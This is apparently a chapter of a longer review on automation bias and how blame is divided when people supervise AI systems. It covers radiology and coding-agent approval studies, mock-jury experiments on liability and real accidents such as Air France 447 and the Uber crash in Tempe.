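*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

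The AI product was fictional, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists miss a real product's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports harm from wrong AI advice, which pushed accuracy well below its usual level in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals.

It is unclear whether automation bias should excuse a supervisor. The radiologists had the images and the training to read them, so in one sense they could have caught the errors. But if even very experienced radiologists get fewer than half of these cases right, it seems unfair to call a radiologist careless for missing one. The hospital could perhaps do more to prevent such errors, for example by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the machine's.

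### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent that asks permission to run a command waits for an answer, so its supervisor has more time to decide than a driver does. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, approve 97% of its permission requests; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking.

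Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an agent and, at some point in each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But that doesn't easily explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests, since what they had to lose didn't change during a session.

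People seem to check more carefully when they have something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take particular actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users didn't want to answer hundreds of requests per session. These users gave up their chance to check, though checking might not have helped much. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do, so users lacked the information to prevent the harm. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever is in that script.

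Even people who are careful in other ways approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that warning people about the risks won't be enough to make them check.

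The demands of supervision may help explain this. In the same survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as tracking changes across files, very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

Some people who stop approving individual actions still supervise. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which may be a better use of their attention.

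### Errors that people don't know they have missed

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they had no obvious reason to look again.

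Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Visible failures made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a supervisor's attention fades when the machine works well.

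Participants also did much better on easier tasks, fixing the defect 75% of the time in the easiest and 8% of the time in the hardest. These rates could help us judge whether a supervisor was careless. We have some reason to blame someone who missed an error that three in four people would have caught, but we can infer little about someone who missed an error that only one in twelve would have caught.

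Better displays may help supervisors less than their designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports a test in which 12 participants checked the answers of an agent that searches the web. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Like an override button, such an interface could make supervisors look more capable than they are.

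Low catch rates also affect how much blame the developer deserves. If the developer of the triage software knew that nurses would catch only 13.6% of dangerous rankings, its degree of blame for each low ranking would be about 1/231, not much less than the 1/200 it would have if no nurses checked the rankings.

### How much of the outcome the supervisor decides

Catch rates measure how often supervisors succeed, but not how much they influence the overall outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring a person's share of causal responsibility by how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the person always follows the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person ignores it completely, because all the uncertainty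 remains.

Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain to happen has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the person's final decision, the person's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

Here H(X) is the entropy of the decision, H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. (Their 2019 paper has a misprint in this formula, with H(X) in place of H(Y) in the numerator.)

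Suppose the triage software labels half of all patients "urgent" and half "can wait", and the nurse overrules 5% of each. The final labels are also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the software's recommendation, there is a 95% chance that the final label matches it. The remaining entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, which is about 0.07 + 0.22, or 0.29 bits. The nurse's share is therefore about 0.29.

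Overruling 5% of recommendations gives the nurse 29% of the responsibility because the measure tracks how predictable the nurse's decisions are from the software's output, and even occasional disagreement makes them much less predictable. A nurse who reversed every recommendation would get a share of 0%, because we could still predict every decision from the output. The formula also doesn't account for whether the nurse was right. Overruling 5% of each label at random would give the same 29% as overruling only the software's mistakes, so a high share doesn't show that a supervisor can prevent harm.

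Chockler and Halpern's score gives the nurse full responsibility for a particular death that a different decision would have prevented, even if the nurse almost never overrules the software. Douer and Meyer instead average over all the patients the nurse sees, which is more useful for deciding whether the hospital has given the nurse a real role.

They applied their measure to a weapon that identifies targets and needs a human either to authorise an attack (in the loop) or to stop it (on the loop). Ignoring differences in timing, the human's share was the same in both cases. It fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, provided that the human and the designers agreed on how bad each kind of error was. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the operator was lazy. Someone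 supervising a much more accurate machine should usually accept its decisions, even though this can look like rubber-stamping.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the measure on 60 students, who judged from the lengths of rectangles whether a factory's products were defective. A red or green light showed them a classification system's decision. The task was harder for half the students, and each student used both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

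| Student | System | Best possible share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students took on far too much responsibility when they had an accurate system. They would have done better by following the light every time. Putting people in charge of a machine can therefore add errors, especially if they overestimate their own ability.

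The students' sense of their own responsibility was close to their measured responsibility when the researchers put both on a common scale. The students rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had relied on each system and how much it had helped them. Among the less accurate students, felt responsibility averaged 4.3 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Among the accurate students, it averaged 4.9 and 3.9. The students' ratings of another person in the same position followed a similar pattern.

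These students had just done the job themselves, nobody had been hurt, and most of the questions were about contribution rather than blame. People who have only read about an accident may not take a supervisor's limits into account in the same way.

### Blaming a driver who was less able to respond

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this with 250 licensed drivers and excluded 12 of them for failing attention checks. Each participant read about a driver called Robyn, whose partly automated car has been driving without trouble for a long time. The car encounters a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn doesn't take over, and the car crashes.

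In one of the five versions, Robyn is paying full attention. In two others, Robyn is distracted for a few seconds, either by looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner. In the last two, which the researchers intended as longer distractions, Robyn reads the news or daydreams about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and how able Robyn would be to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were, each on a separate 100-point scale.

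Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware and therefore less able to take control, but they still held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. The length of the distraction made no reliable difference. In the statistical model, rating Robyn 10 points less able to respond went with a responsibility rating less than 1 point lower, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

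Participants held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than Robyn, and didn't hold them more responsible when Robyn was less able to respond. Every version of the study had a supervisor, so it can't show whether supervision itself makes people blame the driver more or the car less. It suggests that when people can blame a supervisor, evidence that the supervisor was less able to act doesn't reduce that blame or shift any of it to the machine or its maker.

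Many participants explained their ratings by saying that Robyn was supposed to supervise, had chosen to use the car, or should have known from the manual what to expect. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. Most participants had little or no experience of partly automated cars, and the researchers didn't tell them how hard it is to supervise one. Knowing this might have made them more lenient.

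The result fits poorly with the path model of blame, in which a person's capacity to prevent harm should affect how much they are blamed. The job of supervisor may have made Robyn's obligation so clear that participants gave little weight to anything else. In the manual-mode studies, people similarly blamed owners who had a means of taking control but no time to use it.

### Was the driver at fault for looking away?

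One could reply that Robyn was at fault earlier, for choosing to look away. Like the man who locked himself out with an appliance running, a driver who decides to read the news can't use the resulting loss of control as an excuse. If so, participants were right to ignore how able Robyn was to respond when the car signaled for help.

This is a good reply for the podcast and the news, but not for the daydreams. People don't usually choose to daydream, and dull supervision makes daydreaming more likely. If participants had been blaming Robyn for an earlier choice, they should have been more lenient when there was no such choice. Instead, they held Robyn about equally responsible with or without one.

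Participants gave similar reasons for both kinds of distraction, so many of them may not have noticed the difference, and the results don't rule out a small effect. The longer daydream is also a poor match for the few minutes spent reading the news, because Robyn is described as inattentive for only "a few seconds".

A defender of the participants could heavily blame Robyn for the still earlier decision to use a car that needs constant watching, but only if Robyn knew how badly people do at watching. The same condition applies to the nurse who accepts an impossible job. A manufacturer is more likely than its customers to know how badly people do at this.

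Looking away also cannot explain why participants mainly blamed Robyn in the version where Robyn was paying full attention. Participants were told only that the takeover had to be immediate, so they may have assumed that an attentive driver had time to react. Researchers could test this by keeping the driver attentive and varying the warning from ten seconds down to the half-second that some real cars give.

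## Mock-jury studies of fault shared by people and machines

Blame matters most to a supervisor when a court assigns it, and mock-jury studies come closer to a court's decision than ordinary vignettes do. In these studies, people who could serve on a jury read about an invented lawsuit. The researchers may give them a legal definition of fault, ask them to divide fault by percentage, or show them how much money each percentage would cost. These details could change the results. For example, someone who loosely calls a nurse "responsible" might find no fault after learning that legal fault means a lack of reasonable care.

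But mock jurors have an easier job than real ones. Those in the studies below mostly answered alone and online, so nobody challenged their first impressions. They didn't hear lawyers or witnesses. In a real trial, the nurse's side might call an expert to testify about how badly people monitor machines, and the developer's side might call another to disagree. The mock jurors also knew that nobody would lose money. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but the verdict lawyers expect still influences the size of the settlement.

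### How fault becomes payment

Suppose the man with the torn aorta survives but suffers a loss of $100,000, and no one can tell which part of it each party caused. He sues the developer and the hospital, which is legally responsible for its nurse's actions. The jury finds the hospital 60% at fault, the developer 30%, and the man himself 10%, because he didn't mention his family's history of heart trouble when the nurse asked. In American law, what he receives depends on two kinds of rule, which Nguyen and colleagues explain with a similar example.

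One kind deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, the man loses only his own share and can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, he gets nothing, because even 1% of the fault bars recovery. Many states have a compromise, such as barring victims who are at least 50% at fault. A victim with 49% of the fault would then get $51,000.

The other kind deals with the defendants. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the hospital owes $60,000 and the developer $30,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the man gets only $60,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, so the hospital would have to cover the bankrupt developer's share. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant with most of the fault, for instance at least 51%. The hospital could then owe the whole $90,000, but the developer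 could never owe more than its $30,000.

If damages are $100,000, a developer under several liability saves $1,000 for every percentage point of fault that the jury moves from it to a supervisor, even if the jurors think no better of the machine. The victim loses that money if the supervisor is a driver with no savings or insurance. Joint and several liability protects the victim from this loss, but not from the loss of damages when jurors move fault to the victim.

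### When a machine hands over to a human

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked how jurors would divide fault after a "handoff" from a machine to a human. The term covers both a driver taking over from a car and a person having to act on a machine's recommendation.

In the first study, 30 Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 reports of crashes in which a car had told its driver to take over. The reports varied in how much driving the human had done recently, how difficult the situation was, and how long after the takeover the car crashed. Participants assigned fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's fault), and the average was 12.5. Two further groups of 30 could blame the AI's developers or the company that made it, instead of the AI. Their averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so they blamed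 drivers almost as much as the first group did.

The public may judge fault and payment separately, though. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

Another 35 people read one crash report each and answered questions about blame, legal liability and "proximate cause", a cause connected closely enough to a harm to make someone legally liable for it. Their answers were much the same whichever term the question used. Jurors may therefore merge ideas that are legally distinct. However, a judge would explain the terms at greater length, and a sample of 35 could easily miss a small difference.

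It is hard to say how much of this is bias. In some reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, and jurors could reasonably treat that as an ordinary driving accident. In others, the driver had only moments, and jurors on average still put most of the fault on the driver. Avery's complaint is strongest in these cases. The car handed over control in every report, so the study can't show how people would have judged the same car without a supervisor. Because jurors answered on a single scale, it also can't show whether they blamed the driver more or the machine less.

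In part of Avery's second experiment, 130 people were told about a judge who set bail, the money that defendants must put up to stay out of jail before trial. An expert adviser recommended an amount in each case. The adviser was an AI system for half the participants and a person for the other half. The judge had to review every case rather than rely on the recommendation alone, but rarely departed from it. One day, the adviser recommended $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge agreed. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the case against him collapsed. Auditors later concluded that the amount might have resulted from racial bias.

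On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), the average was 46.8 when the adviser was human, which is statistically indistinguishable from an equal split. When the adviser was an AI system, the average was 37.6, so the judge got most of the fault. Having the final decision therefore didn't bring the judge extra fault when the adviser was human. Awad and colleagues similarly found that a human driver and a human supervisor got similar blame for the same crash.

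The average of 37.6 is a moderate lean towards the judge, although Avery says participants "overwhelmingly" blamed the judge over the AI system. The 9-point gap between the two versions is about as large as the gaps Nyilasy and colleagues found in bank-lending teams. The average was much further from an equal split in the car study, perhaps because the cars had recognised a problem and asked for help, while the AI adviser had made an obvious mistake.

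### Can a machine do wrong?

Avery's explanation begins with research on how moral judgements affect judgements about causes. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none when she later needs to write down a message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant hadn't, even though they had done the same thing. If people more readily see someone as a cause when that person has done wrong, and they think a machine can't do wrong, they may see the nearest human as the cause instead of the machine.

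The bail study gives this idea some support. Participants rated how far each party had the moral capacity needed for its task, and the averages out of 100 were 63 for the judge, 50 for the human adviser and 18 for the AI system. Parties with higher ratings tended to receive more fault, but the relationship was weak. Ten more points of moral capacity went with only about one more point of fault, so the difference between the two advisers' ratings would account for less than 4 points of fault. Participants also rated moral capacity after assigning fault, a weakness shared by Nyilasy and colleagues' ratings of autonomy.

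Avery's results also bear on the moral crumple zone, which protects the technology by letting blame fall on the operator. Avery points out that ordinary people lean towards blaming the human even though they have no reason to protect a car company or a bail algorithm. A company may therefore benefit from a moral crumple zone without doing anything to create one.

### Teaching jurors about handovers

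If jurors blame supervisors because they don't know how hard supervision is, telling them should reduce that blame. Avery tested this with 80 people who read the version of the bail story with the AI adviser. Half also read about research showing that handovers put the person taking over at a disadvantage. The average rating was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, so the lean towards blaming the judge disappeared.

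This is encouraging for supervisors, but the study was small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The mock jurors were also told plainly that handovers set people up to fail. A real jury would probably hear another expert argue that this judge had time to read the file and should have noticed a bail eight times the usual amount. That would be a fair point, since the judge's problem was a tendency to trust the machine, not a lack of time. A driver with two seconds to react has a better excuse, but Avery didn't test the information on the car crashes.

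The answers also varied more among people who read the information. Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge more, perhaps because they thought someone in a job known to be error-prone should take extra care. So the average may hide a risk for defence lawyers, because a few jurors who react this way could make a unanimous verdict harder to get.

The study shows that information about human limits can change how people divide fault, but not how they should divide it. That depends on how likely the judge was to catch the mistake, so an average of 50 isn't necessarily correct either.

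### Where the machine's share goes

Avery's participants could assign fault to the AI system, but a real jury can't make it pay, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied who gets the machine's share of the fault when jurors learn this. Their 199 participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party was at fault if it had failed to take reasonable care, the harm probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four invented cases, in three phases.

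In the first phase, the mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the user of the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system couldn't bear fault and divided all of the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned rules for turning fault into payment and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

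About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks (69 of 190) gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the system more often when the company had contributed to the harm. In a case about deleted data, 37% of verdicts assigned some fault to the system, compared with 10% in a case about a weight-loss plan, in which the system had given a suitable warning. Some participants treated the system as independent of the company, and one said it had "some" latitude of its own. Others blamed it a little but thought its behaviour was really up to the company.

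In another of the cases, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains its system on the upload, the system later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. The author's publisher had advised him to consider sharing the novel through a link that didn't allow downloads, but he forgot. Three participants divided the fault identically in the first phase and then went separate ways:

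| | Author's fault | Editor's fault | Company's fault | AI system's fault | Author receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% | – | – |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 35% | 55% | – | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 41% | 47% | – | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 45% | 30% | – | $75,000 | $30,000 |

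The payments assume comparative negligence and several liability. Juror A gave the machine's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up everybody's share in proportion, which slightly increased the fault of the author and the editor. Juror C raised the author's and editor's shares much more and lowered the company's.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to someone other than the company. Whether Juror B's verdict counts as leakage depends on where the machine's share should have gone. If the company should have taken all of it, B's and C's verdicts both count, as do 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) that had given the system some fault. If scaling up the other shares in proportion is acceptable, C's verdict counts but B's doesn't, and the rate falls to 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The second count leaves out two verdicts that had given the system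 all the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up.

Both approaches have legal precedents. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, and in *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the employer's total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A court that treated an AI system like an employee would do what Juror A did. But when one defendant can't pay, American courts and statutes more often divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault, as Juror B did. In a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, this method turned shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%.

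The lower figure, 27%, is better evidence of a tendency to blame the people nearest to the harm, because many jurors counted in the higher figure were probably just making their percentages add up to 100. Even 27% may be somewhat too high. There was no control group that answered twice without learning that the AI system couldn't bear fault, so some of the changes may have occurred because people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who thinks companies should pay for whatever their machines do wrong, since it counts every case in which the company escaped part of the machine's share.

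Among the verdicts that leaked blame by the broader measure, 31 leaked it only to the user, 23 only to the victim and 17 to both. The study didn't compare versions with and without a supervisor, so it can't show whether supervision makes people blame the machine less. It does suggest that experiments in which people can blame a machine may underestimate how much fault a supervisor would receive in court. For example, some of the fault that participants in a triage experiment assign to the software could end up with the nurse.

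### Do jurors bend the facts to reach a result?

Rules with thresholds give jurors a reason to adjust their findings. A juror who feels sorry for a victim with 50% of the fault can let the victim recover damages by writing 49%. In the third phase of the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one participant made that change but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for all the damages, and explained the change with a new assumption about what the company had told its customers. None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the money in their explanations.

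Few participants changed their verdicts enough to cross a threshold. Among those who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts moved across it. Among those who learned only rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 verdicts made an equivalent move. Across all the rules, learning about a threshold raised the share of verdicts on the side that favoured the victim by about 4 percentage points.

Real juries may bend the facts more often. Participants in the experiment had already committed to percentages, which the researchers showed them again, and many had started too far from a threshold for a small adjustment to matter. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue (2012), who analyzed real verdicts and found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where the victim would then receive nothing. The states may differ in other ways, but those jurors had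 met the victim and had real money to award. All the participants in the experiment had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were also better educated than a typical jury.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In medical mock-jury studies, participants judge whether a doctor should have agreed with a machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient.

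Participants didn't give a verdict, so the study has no liability rates. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, which is close to the question that decides many malpractice cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The German doctors in the study therefore imagined being such an expert, while the other participants imagined being jurors. A higher rating means that the doctor seemed more reasonable:

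| AI recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' rating for accepting the unusual dose as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

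In the first study, doctors were safest when they accepted a recommendation of standard care and least safe when they rejected one. When the AI system recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose didn't protect the doctor, and participants thought this slightly less reasonable than accepting the recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues found no reliable difference between these two decisions in any of their groups. Neither study gives doctors much reason to fear following unusual AI advice, although legal scholars had worried that doctors would be afraid to do so because the law favours standard care.

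These results also fit the suggestion that a nurse might get more blame for overruling a good ranking than for approving a bad one. The patient was harmed in every version, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and, as Tobia and colleagues interpret the story, right when the doctor rejected it. American participants were more forgiving of the doctor who accepted bad advice than of the one who rejected good advice. Doctors who know this have a legal reason to agree with the machine, even though they are supposed to check its advice and sometimes disagree.

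That incentive is weaker than it looks in the table, because a doctor gets sued only if something goes wrong. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who is confident that the advice will hurt the patient should still reject it, since avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was also much smaller in the second American sample, at 0.71 points compared with 1.90 in the first. Americans may have become less impressed by AI advice between 2020 and 2023, when researchers began collecting the second sample, but two surveys aren't enough to establish that.

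### Radiologists who miss what an AI system found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people gave verdicts in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

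A machine that makes the same mistake therefore gives the radiologist little or no protection. The drop from 56% to 50% could be chance, because participants were split among five versions of the story, with at most a few hundred people in each group. The radiologist's position is much worse when the machine gets the answer right, perhaps because this proves to jurors that the bleed could have been seen. In the path model's terms, the radiologist then seems more able to have prevented the harm.

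That proof is weaker if the system also flags many healthy brains, because a radiologist then has to dismiss most of its warnings. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and the study tested this by telling some participants how often the system was wrong. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned how often its all-clear results were mistaken. Perhaps they concluded that the radiologist had good reason to trust an all-clear. This is further evidence that jurors respond to facts about the conditions supervisors work in, at least when someone tells them those facts.

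The participants decided only whether the radiologist was liable. Participants in the studies of chemotherapy advice likewise judged only the doctor. None of these studies can show whether having a human check the AI system's work protects the system's developer, and a real patient might well sue both the doctor and the developer.

A hospital can also change how jurors see its radiologists by changing the way the radiologists work. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up published in March 2026, in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed after reading the scan either once or twice. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% held the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two. The second reading didn't help the patient, since the radiologist missed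 the bleed either way. Jurors may have reasonably seen it as a sign of care, or concluded that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. But a hospital could also add a hurried second reading mainly to impress a jury. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI system has missed the abnormality too.

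## Who was blamed, charged and made to pay after real failures

After a real failure, people can lose money or go to prison, and investigators can sometimes work out to a fraction of a second what the supervisor could have done. But nobody can repeat an accident without the supervisor, so real cases give weaker evidence than experiments do of whether supervision changed how much anyone was blamed. Public blame, prosecution and payment also need to be considered separately, because each can fall on a different party after the same accident.

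### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish built the idea of the moral crumple zone mainly on two accidents. In the first, on 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off because they thought there was too much water in the system. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

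The operators had plenty of time but not the right information. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. There was also no indicator to show that a worker had left a valve in the wrong position two days earlier. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. The presidential commission that investigated found deeper problems at the plant and recommended paying more attention to how people and equipment work together. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. This fits both halves of the claim, because the commission faulted people and excused the machine, though "human failures" could include those of managers as well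 as operators.

The second accident was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. A pilot raised the nose when the crew needed to lower it. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

This crew did have time, and Elish thinks they should have known enough to recover, at least at first. But the cockpit made it hard to see what was happening. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly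 automated planes and had less practice flying by hand.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including how the plane's systems gave feedback, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish suggests why the technology might escape blame in such cases. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. The same would apply to any machine that regulators certify separately from the person who supervises it.

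Still, a few accidents chosen to illustrate a pattern can't show how common it is. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but reported that it hadn't. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

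Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Patients' pain was also the only sign the technicians had that anything was wrong. People may therefore excuse an operator who clearly could not have prevented the harm, although participants in the study of Robyn's crash made little allowance for a driver who was only less able to prevent it.

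Measuring how often operators take undeserved blame would require collecting every accident of a certain kind, including the obscure ones, and comparing the blame each operator received with what that operator could have done. Elish's article concerns public perceptions rather than legal liability, so it is not a guide to who was prosecuted or who paid.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The crash behind Copp and colleagues' story of Kate and her phone left much better records. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber as its safety driver, was behind the wheel. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System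 and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the car and Vasquez did:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
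| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers had encountered such pedestrians before.

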